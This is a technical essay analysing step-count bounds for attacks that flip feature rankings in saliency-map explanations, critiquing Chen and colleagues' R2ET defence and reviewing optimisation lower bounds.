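For illustration, take η = 0.1, γ = 0.5, L_g = 10, L_J = 2, an initial radius of 1, a range h_up − h_low of 1, and ε = 0.01.

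| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Radius at which the algorithm accepts every step | 0.00082 |
| Floor for the radius | 0.00041 |
| Rejected steps, at most | 11 |
| Guaranteed fall in the target per accepted step | 0.00000041 |
| Accepted steps, at most | 2.5 million |
| The same for 64 pairs, one run each | 158 million |

The guaranteed fall is tiny because the proof assumes the worst value of every quantity at once. In the two-feature example the gap's gradient is constant, but Cartis and colleagues require L_g to be at least 1. With L_g = 1, L_J = 2 and the other settings as above, the guaranteed fall is 0.00000225 per step, and the bound on the steps to a flip is about 270,000, compared with 61 steps in the actual run.

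The difference has three causes. The proof assumes that the radius is at its floor, but in the example it never shrinks. The proof also takes the slope of the gap to be only ε, or 0.01, while the actual slope is 2.12. Finally, because η is 0.1, the proof assumes only a tenth of the predicted fall, while the full predicted fall occurs in the example. Cartis and colleagues expected this kind of slack and welcomed it as a sign that the bound is pessimistic.

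The inequality for h also gives something more useful than the published theorem. The range h_up − h_low matters for how long the search could go on, but an attacker can stop at the first flip. Unless the search stalls first, the gap turns negative within

(h(x₀) + ε)/(κ₂ε²)

accepted steps, where the extra ε more than covers the last step from zero to a negative value. In the credit example with six features, the gap between education and spouse was 0.3. With the constants in the table, the bound for flipping that pair is about 760,000 steps instead of 2.5 million.

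### From one gap to many

Chen and colleagues give each of the m gaps its own target and its own merit function, and all the merit functions equal ε at the start of each iteration. The attack looks for the step within the radius that makes the largest of the m linear models as small as possible. If that largest value is below ε, the step lowers every model. The attack accepts the step only if all m gaps pass the ratio test, and it stops when χ drops below ε for any of them.

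Choosing a step by its worst objective is a standard idea in multiobjective optimisation, the study of minimising several functions together. *Auto-conditioned Gradient Descent Methods for Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) reviews a steepest-descent method from 2000 that minimises the largest of the objectives' slopes plus half the squared length of the step. That method penalises long steps, whereas the trust-region attack caps their length. In *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization*, Fliege, Vaz and Vicente (2018) proved that gradient descent without constraints has the same worst-case rates on several objectives as on one. Chen and colleagues wanted a similar result with constraints on both the input and the prediction.

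Their proof needs every gap's model to fall by at least Δ times that gap's own χ. For this they cite a lemma by Cartis and colleagues, but that lemma covers only a step chosen for a single function. A step chosen for all the gaps together may do much worse, and in the three-feature example it fails completely. Either gap could reach its target if the attack worked on that gap alone, so χ is large for both and the stopping rule doesn't apply. But any step that lowers one gap raises the other by the same amount. The best joint step is therefore zero, which makes the acceptance ratio zero divided by zero and leaves the attack stuck without having met its stopping rule.

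An input like this is Pareto critical, meaning no direction lowers all the objectives at once. *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (Sampaio, 2025) measures how close an input is to this state by the length of the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. In the three-feature example, the two gradients are exact opposites, so their plain average is zero at every input. Chen and colleagues considered stopping at Pareto critical inputs but decided against it, because Pareto criticality doesn't show that any single gap has become small. The objection is fair, but an algorithm that must lower every gap at once can't get past such an input.

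One repair is to change the stopping rule. Let χ be the most that the largest of the m models could fall within a distance of 1. The largest of several convex functions is itself convex, so going a fraction of the way still achieves at least that fraction of the fall, and the rest of the proof goes through with L_g as the greatest of the gaps' constants. Every target then falls by at least κ₂ε² at every accepted step, including the target for the smallest gap. So unless the attack first comes close to a Pareto critical point, the first flip arrives within

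(smallest initial gap + ε)/(κ₂ε²)

accepted steps. The number of pairs does not appear in this formula. With a smallest gap of 0.3 it gives 760,000 steps again, whether the model has nine pairs or 325,250.

In the 2022 version of their work, Chen and colleagues respond to a stalled attack by dropping the gaps that it can't lower further and running it again on the others. Each run removes at least one gap, so there are at most m runs, where m is the number of pairs, and the total is at most m(h_up − h_low)κ/ε² steps. But in the three-feature example this rule wouldn't drop anything, because the attack could lower either gap on its own.

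The attacker can avoid the problem by taking the pairs one at a time and starting from the original input each time. The single-gap count then applies to every run, so the total is still at most m times the bound for one run. In the three-feature example, the first run flips its pair at the 51st step because the gap starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.01 per step. With the illustrative constants, the bound on the total is 158 million steps for the 64 pairs in COMPAS and about 800 billion for the 325,250 pairs in the ADHD data.

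The bound with the factor m therefore still holds, but for a simpler algorithm than the one Chen and colleagues describe. It bounds the time until the attacker either flips a pair or gives up, and giving up shows only that every run got stuck. Sampaio proves a lower bound with the same 1/ε² dependence for first-order methods on several objectives, so choosing the steps more cleverly cannot improve that dependence in the worst case.

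### How the attacker's limits enter

Chen and colleagues limit how much their attacker can change the class probabilities and how much it can change the input. They merge the two limits by appending the input to the list of the model's outputs and requiring the combined list to stay within ε of its original value. Merging the limits causes two problems.

The same ε sets both the algorithm's tolerance and the perturbation budget. With ε = 0.01, the input may move by no more than 0.01, which is too little to cause a flip in the two-feature example. A smaller ε raises the bound on the number of steps but also shrinks the perturbation budget, so bounds computed for different values of ε apply to different attackers.

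The merged constraint also penalises every move. At the original input, the merit function is ε because the gap is ε above its target. The attack cannot bring the linear model down to zero, because it would have to reach the target without moving. So χ starts below ε, and under the published stopping rule the attack ends without taking a step.

The original paper had a related problem. Cartis, Gould and Toint (2016), in *Corrigendum*, withdrew the lemma that a small χ guarantees an approximate critical point of the constrained problem. The merit function is always ε at the start of an iteration and the linear model can't fall below zero, so χ is never more than ε. A single tolerance therefore isn't enough, because every input the algorithm visits satisfies the condition that χ is at most ε, whether or not it is critical.

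Their correction uses two tolerances, one for exceeding the limits and a smaller one for χ. It also handles limits as inequalities, so that only the excess counts and a move within the budget costs nothing. For example, the attacker can write a budget of ρ as

ρ² − ‖x − x₀‖² ≥ 0.

The Jacobian of this constraint has Lipschitz constant 2, the value of L_J in the numerical example. The run on the two-feature model treated its budget this way. The lemmas about the radius and the falling targets still hold after the correction, but the step count uses the smaller tolerance in place of ε.

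Chen and colleagues compute χ within the current radius, whereas Cartis and colleagues always use a distance of 1. If the radius has shrunk to 0.00041, a gap with a slope of 2.12 falls by only 0.0009 within it. That is less than 0.01, so the attack would stop even though the slope is still steep.

The corrected theorem also uses a weaker definition of a critical point. At a critical point under constraints, the gradient of the gap balances a weighted sum of the constraints' gradients, with weights called Lagrange multipliers. Cartis and colleagues divide any remaining imbalance by the size of these weights, so an input with very large weights can count as critical even when the imbalance is large. Birgin, Gardenghi and colleagues prove a bound without this division in *Evaluation complexity for nonlinear constrained optimization using unscaled KKT conditions*. For methods that use only first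 derivatives, their bound grows like 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε². Ignoring constants, this makes it a hundred times larger at ε = 0.01.

The definition of a critical point matters less for an attacker who stops at the first flip. The inequality for the gap holds at every step until the flip, and the definition only affects when the attacker gives up.

### Smoothness, and why ReLU networks fall outside the theorem

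In the NeurIPS version, Chen and colleagues assume that the model's outputs and the gaps are continuously differentiable and that the gaps are bounded. Their proof also uses L_g and L_J, but they never assume that these constants exist. The 2022 version lists three assumptions, two of which are word-for-word identical. Cartis and colleagues state the missing assumption, which is that the Jacobian of the constraints is Lipschitz everywhere and the gradient of the objective is Lipschitz in a region slightly larger than the one the limits allow.

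The theorem needs this assumption. If the gradient of a gap can change arbitrarily fast, the linear model's error can be arbitrarily large, so neither the radius nor the progress per step has a positive lower bound.

The gradient of the gap between features i and j is Hᵢ − Hⱼ, so L_g bounds how fast the Hessian changes, and therefore bounds the third derivatives of the model's score. It is the same constant as the K that corrected the lower bound on thickness, and a defender has to compute it to get a numerical step bound.

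In a plain ReLU network, the saliency map jumps at the creases, so the gaps are not even continuous. In the earlier example with a crease at x₂ = 0.01, the gap at the origin is 0.5 and its gradient is zero. The attack therefore computes χ = 0 and stops before its first step, although a flip is only 0.01 away.

Replacing ReLU with softplus makes all the derivatives finite, but they may be large. The largest third derivative of a softplus unit grows with the square of β, the sharpness setting. Chen and colleagues tried values of β from 0.5 to 100 in their softplus models. Raising β from 1 to 100 multiplies that derivative by 10,000. If L_g increases by the same factor, from 10 to 100,000, the bound in the numerical example rises from 2.5 million steps to about 22 billion.

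Cartis and colleagues warn that some of the constants in their bound may grow with the dimension of the problem (here n, the number of inputs), possibly exponentially, even though the formula for κ₂ doesn't contain n.

### What one iteration costs

The theorem bounds the number of iterations, and each iteration uses the value and gradient of every gap. One backward pass through the network, the standard way to compute a gradient, gives the whole saliency map and therefore the values of all the gaps. But according to Chen and colleagues, the gradient of a single gap takes at least two backward passes, one to compute the saliency map and one to differentiate it.

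The attacker needs every row of the Hessian to get the gradients of all m gaps, and each row takes roughly one more pass. That is 17 passes per iteration for COMPAS and about 6,556 for the ADHD data. The gradient of the sum of the gaps takes only two passes however many gaps there are, which makes the sum attractive in practice despite its theoretical defects. Chen and colleagues used exact Hessians only on their tabular datasets, because they required too much computation elsewhere.

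The attacker must then find the joint step. This is a convex problem that standard solvers can handle, but its size grows with the number of pairs. Each gap adds two linear inequalities, because the merit function contains an absolute value. There are 128 inequalities for COMPAS and 650,500 for the ADHD data, in more than 6,500 unknowns. The published stopping rule also requires a separate minimisation for each gap, which adds 325,250 small problems per iteration for the ADHD data. The repaired rule requires only one. The bound leaves out all this work, because Cartis and colleagues count only evaluations of the functions and their derivatives.

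Taking the pairs one at a time takes much less computation per iteration. Each iteration needs two backward passes and the solution of a small convex problem, regardless of the number of features. The COMPAS models have 32 hidden units, so a pass through one is fast. Under the illustrative constants, the worst case of 158 million iterations requires 316 million passes, which would take less than four days at 1,000 passes per second.

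## What the upper bound says about robustness

Chen and colleagues use their upper bound on attack steps as a measure of robustness, and conclude from it that explanations are harder to attack when the gaps are larger. Their full reasoning has four parts.

1. Training that enlarges the gaps between the top-k features and the rest tends to widen the range h_up − h_low.
2. A wider range raises the upper bound on the number of iterations.
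3. A higher upper bound means that attacks take more iterations.
4. If attacks take more iterations, the explanation is more robust.

Chen and colleagues state the claim about the range, and they define robustness by how long the attacker takes to flip the first pair. The weakest part of the inference is the step from a higher upper bound to slower attacks, which they never argue for.

The two-feature model of income and savings is simple enough to test all four on. Each row below changes one thing about the model. Every row uses a perturbation budget of 0.4, a tolerance of 0.01, and the other constants from the earlier 61-step run.

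| Model | Starting gap | Range of the gap | Upper bound on steps | Steps to a flip | Distance to nearest flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 1.70 | 760,000 | 61 | 0.28 |
| Income's score raised by 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.70 | 760,000 | No flip within budget | 0.47 |
| Curvature doubled | 0.6 | 3.39 | 1.5 million | 61 | 0.14 |
| Curvature halved | 0.6 | 0.85 | 380,000 | No flip within budget | 0.57 |
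| Whole score doubled | 1.2 | 3.39 | 1.5 million | 121 | 0.28 |

Raising income's score makes the explanation safe, because the nearest flip then lies outside the budget, but it doesn't change the upper bound. The range depends on how much the gap can change within the budget, which in this model doesn't depend on where the gap starts. A wide range can be a sign of a fragile explanation. Doubling the curvature halves the distance to the nearest flip but doubles the bound, because the range includes how far the gap can fall below zero.

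With several pairs, h_up comes from the gap that can rise highest and h_low from the gap that can fall lowest. In the credit example with six features, raising the savings score from 1.2 to 2.2 would increase the largest gap from 1.1 to 2.1 but leave the smallest, between education and spouse, at 0.3. The repaired bound from the previous section uses the smallest initial gap instead of the range, so training that enlarges the gaps does raise this bound, provided it enlarges the smallest one.

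But the repaired bound is still a maximum, so it doesn't guarantee the defender a minimum number of attack steps. When the curvature doubles, the published bound rises by about 750,000 steps, but the attack still takes 61. In the 2022 version of their work, Chen and colleagues call the bound pessimistic for the defender because it concerns the first flip of any pair. That is a strict standard, but a bound that is pessimistic for the defender would have to be a minimum for every attacker, and theirs is only a maximum for one.

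The bound also covers searches that fail. In the two rows without a flip, the algorithm reaches the edge of the budget while the gap is still positive and stops at an approximate critical point. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the algorithm's targets may never fall below zero. The bound is therefore 760,000 steps whether or not the attacker can change the model's explanation.

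An attack can take more steps without the explanation being more robust. Doubling the whole score raises the number of steps from 61 to 121, but the attack follows the same path to the same flip. It takes more steps only because the gap is twice as large and each step still lowers it by 0.01. An attacker who doubles the tolerance to 0.02 is back to 61 steps.

### Smoother models

Making a model smoother lowers the upper bound on attack steps but raises the distance bound. In the two-feature model, halving the curvature halves the upper bound on steps and doubles the distance to the nearest flip.

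The same conflict arises in softplus networks. In the earlier example, lowering the sharpness β from 100 to 1 cuts the step bound from about 22 billion to 2.5 million. It also divides the largest second derivative of each unit by 100, so if the weights and gaps stayed the same, the distance a defender could guarantee for a network with one hidden layer would grow a hundredfold. A defender who trained for the highest step bound would choose the sharpest network available and end up with a very small guaranteed distance.

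Chen and colleagues notice part of this, remarking in their appendix that smoother gaps let the attacker search within a larger radius and make more progress per step. By that reasoning, smoothing a model should make its explanations easier to attack. Yet their training method penalises a large Hessian, which makes the model smoother. The distance bound is a good reason for that penalty, although the step bound is a reason against it.

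### The bound as a guide for training

Their best reply is that the bound only has to point training in a useful direction, and that experiments show whether it does. The training method doesn't depend on the step bound in any case. They call it R2ET, for Robust Ranking Explanation via Thickness, and derive it from the lower bound on thickness. It minimises

classification loss − λ₁ · (sum of the gaps) + λ₂ · ‖H‖,

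where H is the Hessian at each training example and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the two added terms. In place of R2ET's two extra backward passes, standard adversarial training would attack every training example in every round, with around 40 iterations each time.

Chen and colleagues also prove that R2ET and adversarial training have the same objective. The proof assumes that the scores are linear in the perturbation and gives each pair of features its own perturbation, with a limit on the combined size of the perturbations. The scores are not actually linear, and a real attacker has to use one perturbation for all the pairs, so the result is better read as an analogy than as a guarantee.

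Another theorem by Chen and colleagues covers random perturbations. It compares the expected share of flipped pairs with the share of pairs whose original gap is smaller than some margin u, and bounds the probability that the first exceeds the second by more than s. The bound gets tighter as u increases, which favours larger gaps. However, the theorem assumes that the perturbations preserve the salient features, which is close to what a defender wants to prove. The bound is also weak when the pairs all depend on one another, as they may well do in a single model. Chen and colleagues note that one factor in the bound then approaches 2e^(−2s²) as the number of pairs grows. The other factor is at least 1, so the bound can only fall below 100% once s is more than 0.59, or 59% of all pairs.

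### Counting steps to the first flip

For an R2ET model on COMPAS, Chen and colleagues recorded how many iterations their ranking attack needed to flip the first pair for each defendant. This number correlated at 0.89 with thickness and 0.06 with the Hessian norm. They take this as evidence that thickness measures robustness and that smoothness alone does not.

The attack differed from the algorithm in the theorem. It lowered the sum of the gaps and moved the input by 0.001 per iteration for at most 1,000 iterations. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Ranking Explanations* that this gives a total budget of 1. A flip at iteration 300 therefore lies no more than 0.3 from the original input, so the iteration count partly measures distance. The correlation supports the distance bound at least as well as the step bound. A direct test of either bound would compare the count with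 h_up − h_low or with the safe radius, but the published plots include neither quantity.

The figure of 0.89 also results partly from how thickness was measured. Chen and colleagues measured it along lines from the original inputs to the attacked ones. They must be using the version of thickness based on shares, not the average gap, because they report values between about 0.9 and 1, while no saliency score of the undefended COMPAS model is much above 0.3. Suppose that an attack moves in a straight line and flips one of the 64 pairs at iteration 200 of 1,000. That pair is in its original order on 20% of the line, so the thickness is 1 − 0.8/64, or 0.9875. A later flip raises both the iteration count and the thickness, because both depend on where the order changes along the attacker's path.

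Measuring thickness with random Gaussian noise instead lowered the correlation on COMPAS to 0.31 for the average over the noisy samples, or 0.58 for the lowest value among them. Both are still well above the 0.06 for the Hessian norm. On BP, a dataset of brain networks, the average under noise did no better than the Hessian norm, with a correlation of 0.11 compared with 0.13.

The distance bound would lead us to expect the weak result for the Hessian norm, because the distance to a flip depends on the gap divided by the Hessian difference, and the two often grow or shrink together. For example, when a model is very confident, the gradient and the Hessian of the class probability are both close to zero. On Adult, another tabular dataset, the correlation between the Hessian norm and the iteration count for R2ET was 0.42, so inputs with more curvature tended to take more iterations to attack.

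On the image and graph datasets, almost every attack flipped a pair in its first iteration, so the number of iterations to the first flip varied too little to correlate with anything. Chen and colleagues instead counted the iterations until P@k fell below 80%. Their theorem is about the first flip, and by that measure the explanations on these datasets had almost no robustness, with or without R2ET. If R2ET helps there, it must do so by limiting how many features the attacker can displace.

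### How many features stay in the top k

R2ET has a large benefit on ADHD, where k is 50. The ranking attack left 45.5% of the top features in place in the undefended model and 71.6% in the R2ET model, so R2ET reduced the number of displaced features from about 27 to about 14. Against the squared-distance attack, P@k rose from 81.1% to 91.3%.

Chen and colleagues also trained models with only one of R2ET's two terms, which lets us separate the effect of larger gaps from that of smoothness. The table gives P@k in per cent after the ranking attack, with k = 8 for the first three datasets and k = 50 for the others.

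| Dataset | Features | Undefended | Smoothing only | Gaps only | Both (R2ET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 28 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Bank | 18 | 83.0 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS | 16 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| MNIST | 784 | 59.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| ADHD | 6,555 | 45.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
| BP | 3,240 | 69.4 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 |

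Training for larger gaps helped on all seven datasets, although by less than two points on CIFAR-10 and BP. This is good evidence for the practical advice, even if the step bound is a poor argument for it. Results from the undefended models also give some support. On Bank, where the gap between the second and third most important features is wide, 97.9% of the top two features survived the attack, compared with only 66.1% on COMPAS, where the gap is narrow.

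Smoothing helped on the four datasets with many features and slightly hurt on the three tabular ones. Chen and colleagues explain that on small datasets, lowering the Hessian norm also shrinks the gaps. If so, the gap may have shrunk faster than the Hessian norm, which would shorten the distance to a flip. On the larger datasets, smoothing helped even though the step bound would suggest the opposite.

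R2ET with both terms did better than every rival defence on only two of these datasets, MNIST and ADHD. On MNIST it beat smoothing alone by half a point, and on Bank it did worse than no defence. On COMPAS, replacing ReLU with softplus gave 99.5%, more than any version of R2ET. Chen and colleagues call R2ET and its variants the best on most datasets, but they count the best of four variants on each dataset. Based on these same results, they recommend the version without smoothing for datasets with few features and the full version for the rest.

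R2ET lost accuracy in exchange for part of its gain on ADHD. Chen and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In the main text, they say every ADHD model they report has an AUC of at least 0.74, but a table in their appendix gives 0.717 for R2ET and 0.766 for the undefended model. Among the models in that table with an AUC within 0.01 of the undefended model's, the best P@k was 58.8%, for a variant of R2ET that compares only pairs near the cut-off. Smoothing alone reached 58.2%. On BP, they discount the win for smoothing because its AUC was about 0.03 below that of their own best variant, but R2ET's loss on ADHD was larger, at about 0.05 compared with the undefended model.

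These tests also favour R2ET because the ranking attack is designed to lower the same sum of gaps that R2ET raises at the training inputs. As the three-feature example showed, an attack on the sum can miss a flip that an attack on a single pair would find. Attacking the smallest gaps one at a time would be a harder test for R2ET, and possibly for its rivals too.

Robustness for one explanation method doesn't always carry over to another. Chen and colleagues trained R2ET models on plain gradients, then explained them with integrated gradients. On ADHD, the R2ET model kept 65.8% of its top features, compared with 56.9% for the undefended model. But on Adult, the best version of R2ET kept 57.3%, compared with 71.8% for the undefended model.

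The claim that training directly on the safe radius hardly converges was true of training from scratch. When Chen and colleagues instead retrained an already trained model for up to ten epochs, the safe-radius objective raised P@k from 87.6% to 93.1% on Adult, from 83.0% to 100% on Bank and from 84.2% to 87.1% on COMPAS. Under the same conditions, the version of R2ET without smoothing reached 100% on Adult and Bank and 97.8% on COMPAS.

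### The comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training did badly in these experiments, lowering P@k from 87.6% to 68.4% on Adult and from 59.0% to 56.0% on MNIST. But Chen and colleagues used a fast version that attacks each training example with a single step, to keep training time similar across the defences.

Stronger versions have since done much better. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) compared nine defences for GradCAM, a method that highlights regions of an image using a network's last convolutional layer. Three were ordinary adversarial training, which only teaches the model to keep its predictions stable. The researchers were surprised that these three worked very well against attacks on explanations and outperformed defences designed for that purpose. They also took only 91 to 96 seconds to train,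 compared with about 600 for versions that included explanations in the training. However, all the existing defences lowered accuracy on unperturbed images, by 5 to 22 percentage points.

R2ET was not among the nine, and GradCAM is not a saliency map, so these results don't settle which defence is better. They suggest that R2ET's lead over adversarial training is partly due to a weak opponent. The advantage of adversarial training may depend on the dataset. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) found that it made explanations more stable on small image datasets but not on a large one. After random noise was added to ImageNet images, integrated gradients kept 26% of their top pixels in an ordinary network and 19% in an adversarially trained one.

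### Whether a first flip matters

P@k drops below 100% at the first flip, because a feature can enter the top k only if another leaves it. With k = 8 on COMPAS, one swap lowers P@k to 87.5%. With k = 50 on ADHD, one swap lowers it to 98% and may involve only the 50th and 51st features, whose scores can be almost equal. Few users would notice such a swap. But a single swap can also add race to the list of reasons for a loan decision, and for a given k, both swaps lower P@k by the same amount. Chen and colleagues sketch versions of thickness that account for a feature's position in the ranking, but leave them for later work.

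For images, Kamath and colleagues argue that top-k overlap makes explanations look more fragile than they are. If every highlighted pixel moves one place to the left, the overlap may fall sharply even though the picture looks the same to a person. The same sensitivity to small shifts makes random noise look like a strong attack. Their proposed measure, LENS (for "locality-sensitive"), counts an original top-k pixel as preserved if a new one lies within w pixels of it. After Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack on MNIST, the ordinary overlap was near 40%, but the LENS score with w = 1 was above 90%, so most of the lost pixels had a new top-k pixel right beside them.

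However, LENS can make explanations look too stable. Two random sets of 100 pixels on an MNIST image overlap by about 13% on average, but their LENS score with w = 1 is about 70%. Random sets of 1,000 pixels on a 224-by-224 image overlap by 2% and have a LENS score of about 62% with w = 3. With the same w, Kamath and colleagues report 71% for integrated gradients on ImageNet after random noise, not far above the score for unrelated explanations.

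They also asked people to compare the explanation of a flower photograph with its altered version, and reported that 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with the top-k overlap. But they counted an answer as agreeing with LENS if the participant saw no difference, found both explanations relevant although different, or preferred the altered one. Only a preference for the original counted as agreeing with the overlap. Participants who always picked one of the two explanations at random would therefore have agreed with LENS about half the time.

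Kamath and colleagues redesigned the attack to lower the LENS score directly, but the new version did worse than the original on both measures. They conclude that attacking such a measure may require fundamentally different ideas. Until someone finds a good attack, a high LENS score after an attack may be due as much to a weak attack as to a robust explanation.

This objection applies to R2ET's gain on MNIST images, from 59.0% to 85.7%, which is measured in exact overlap. Some of the pixels R2ET kept in place might otherwise have moved only slightly. The objection doesn't apply to tabular data, because LENS needs features with neighbours. On a loan application, spouse is no closer to income than race is, and an explanation that replaces income with spouse gives the applicant a different reason.

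## Lower bounds on the work an attack must do

Chen and colleagues' upper bound applies to one attack algorithm, and the lower bound from the safe radius holds only for attackers who limit their step length. Optimisation theorists have proved lower bounds for whole classes of algorithms by counting how many times an algorithm must query a function before it finds an approximate critical point. Complexity theorists have shown that some attacks are hard even for someone who can read every weight in the model.

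### A function that slows gradient descent

Gradient descent reaches an approximate critical point, where the gradient's length is at most ε, within about 1/ε² iterations, ignoring constants. For a long time nobody knew whether it could take that many. Cartis, Gould and Toint (2010) settled the question in *On the Complexity of Steepest Descent, Newton's and Regularized Newton's Methods* by constructing a function on which it does. They first chose the gradient's length after k steps to be 1/(k + 1)^(½+η), where η is a tiny positive number. This choice and the step size determine how far each step goes and how much the function falls. They then joined the resulting points with polynomials into one smooth curve in a single variable. With η = 0.0001, gradient descent on this curve takes about 10,000 steps, almost exactly 1/ε², to bring the gradient down to ε = 0.01.

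η can't be zero. With a step size of 1, each step lowers the function by half the squared gradient. If η were zero, the gradient at step k would be 1/√(k + 1), and the total fall would be half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. But the function has to stay above some lowest value. So no single function can force the method to take on the order of 1/ε² steps for every ε, and Cartis and colleagues conclude that worst-case analysis becomes more pessimistic as ε shrinks.

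Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives, is almost as slow on another function. A version that penalises long steps does better, needing about 1/ε^1.5 steps in the worst case.

On these functions, the search travels about 200 units before the gradient falls to 0.01, while the attacker in our two-feature example had a budget of 0.4. As long as the gradient stays above 0.01, each step is longer than 0.01, so the attacker would reach the edge of that budget within 40 steps. In one dimension, a fixed budget therefore cuts the worst case for gradient descent from the order of 1/ε² to the order of 1/ε. This argument fails with more inputs, because the search can wind around inside the budget.

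### One new coordinate per query

A function built to slow gradient descent may be easy for another algorithm. To slow every algorithm, Carmon and colleagues hide the way down among many dimensions. They start from a chain-like function by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov:

½(x₁ − 1)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)² + ½(x₂ − x₃)² + …

At the origin, only the derivative with respect to x₁ is nonzero, so gradient descent changes only x₁. Once x₁ has moved, the derivative with respect to x₂ becomes nonzero, and the next step can change x₂ too. Each query reveals one new coordinate, so uncovering a chain of 1,000 coordinates takes 1,000 queries.

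A single query can reveal the whole of Nesterov's chain to an algorithm that also computes second derivatives, because the Hessian at the origin has nonzero entries for every coordinate. Carmon and colleagues therefore design a chain in which a coordinate near zero has no effect on any derivative until the coordinate before it has passed ½ in absolute value. The gradient's norm also stays above 1 while any coordinate is below 1 in absolute value. An algorithm therefore can't find a critical point until it has moved all T coordinates, which takes more than T queries.

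This works against algorithms that leave a coordinate alone until some derivative involving it is nonzero. Most common methods do so, including gradient descent, Newton's method and trust-region methods. Another algorithm could guess and move every coordinate at once. Carmon and colleagues defeat guessing by rotating the function so that the hidden directions no longer line up with the inputs. A deterministic algorithm is predictable, so they can choose each hidden direction at right angles to everything the algorithm has queried so far. If the algorithm uses randomness, they choose the rotation at random. In a space with enough dimensions, any guess is then almost at right angles to the hidden directions.

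The exponent depends on how smooth the function is and on which derivatives the algorithm uses. The first three rows below come from this work. The others come from a companion paper, *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017), which covers deterministic algorithms that use only first derivatives.

| Derivatives used | What is Lipschitz | Minimum queries | Best method known in 2017 | Minimum at ε = 0.01 |
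|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Gradient | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| All | Hessian | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε^1.5 | 1,000 |
| All | Third derivatives | 1/ε^1.33 | 1/ε^1.33 | 460 |
| First only | Gradient and Hessian | 1/ε^1.71 | 1/ε^1.75 | 2,700 |
| First only | First three derivatives or more | 1/ε^1.6 | 1/ε^1.67 | 1,600 |
| First only, convex function | Gradient | 1/ε | 1/ε | 100 |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For an attack on a ranking, the function is a gap, so "first derivatives only" still means computing second derivatives of the model's score. Smoother gaps allow faster attacks in the worst case, as in the upper bound.

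### The bound in numbers

The constants change the picture a great deal. For functions with a Lipschitz gradient, the proof by Carmon and colleagues gives a chain of

T = LΔ/(12ℓε²)

coordinates, rounded down, and a minimum of T + 1 queries. Here ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient before they rescale the function. They don't give its value, but it follows from their formulas that ℓ is at least 130. With L = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, T is then at most 6, so the proof guarantees no more than seven queries. The upper bound for gradient descent with the same numbers is 20,000. The two bounds match up to a constant factor, but that factor is about 3,000.

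The number of inputs also limits the bound. Against deterministic algorithms, the proof uses a function with 2T + 1 inputs for a chain of T coordinates. A COMPAS model has 16 inputs, so its chain can have at most seven coordinates and the proof can't guarantee a minimum of more than eight queries, however small ε is. The ADHD model has 6,555 inputs, enough for a chain of 3,277. Against randomised algorithms, the proof uses about 2.75 million × T² × log(4T²) inputs. That is 3.8 million for T = 1, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. Carmon and colleagues don't know whether the randomised bound needs this many inputs or whether a better proof could use fewer.

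With few inputs, other algorithms can use fewer than 1/ε² queries. *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (Hollender and Zampetakis, 2023) shows that the exact rate for functions of two inputs is 1/ε when the search can go anywhere and 1/√ε when it has to stay inside a square. Ignoring constants, that is 100 and 10 queries at ε = 0.01. The paper left the rates for three or more inputs open.

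Limiting the input makes the search easier, which surprised Hollender and Zampetakis, because it changes the definition of a critical point. Inside a square, a point on the edge counts as critical if the function could fall further only by crossing the edge. A limited search can therefore finish sooner and still fail. Two of the attacks on variants of the two-feature model ended at such a point, on the edge of the budget, without a flip.

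The hard functions can occur as gaps between two saliency scores. Suppose a model's score is u·h(z), where u is one input, z stands for several others, and h is any smooth function. The saliency score of u is then h(z), and that of an input v that the model ignores is zero, so the gap between them is h(z). A model could therefore have the chain of switches as its gap, although ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a model.

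### Several gaps and limits on the input

An attacker usually has many gaps to choose from. Sampaio extends the lower bound to this case by giving every objective the same hard function and then adding something different to each. Objective i is

g(z) + ½γ‖w − aᵢ‖²,

where g is the hard function, z and w are separate groups of inputs, γ is a positive constant, and aᵢ is a point that differs between objectives. Any weighted average of the objectives' gradients contains the full gradient of g, so it's at least as long as that gradient. An algorithm therefore can't get close to a Pareto critical point without first finding an approximate critical point of g. The quadratic terms don't help it, because it could have computed them without any queries.

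A single model can also have these objectives as its gaps. Take the score u·g(z) − ½γ·Σ vᵢ‖w − aᵢ‖², with one input vᵢ for each objective. The gap between u and vᵢ then equals objective i. The resulting lower bound is again of order 1/ε² and, like the repaired upper bound, doesn't depend on the number of gaps.

Sampaio's theorem places no constraints on the input. *Lower Complexity Bounds of First-order Methods for Affinely Constrained Composite Non-convex Problems* (2025) makes what it calls the first attempt at such bounds under linear constraints. A cap on the change to each feature is a set of linear constraints, but a requirement to keep the model's prediction the same usually isn't, because the prediction is a nonlinear function of the input.

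### A flip is not a critical point

All of these theorems count queries until the search nears a critical point, but an attacker's goal is to make the gap negative. The two-feature model has no critical points inside the budget, because its gap has a gradient of length 2.12 everywhere. The earlier attack still flipped its ranking in 61 steps, so a lower bound on the queries needed to reach a critical point doesn't protect this model.

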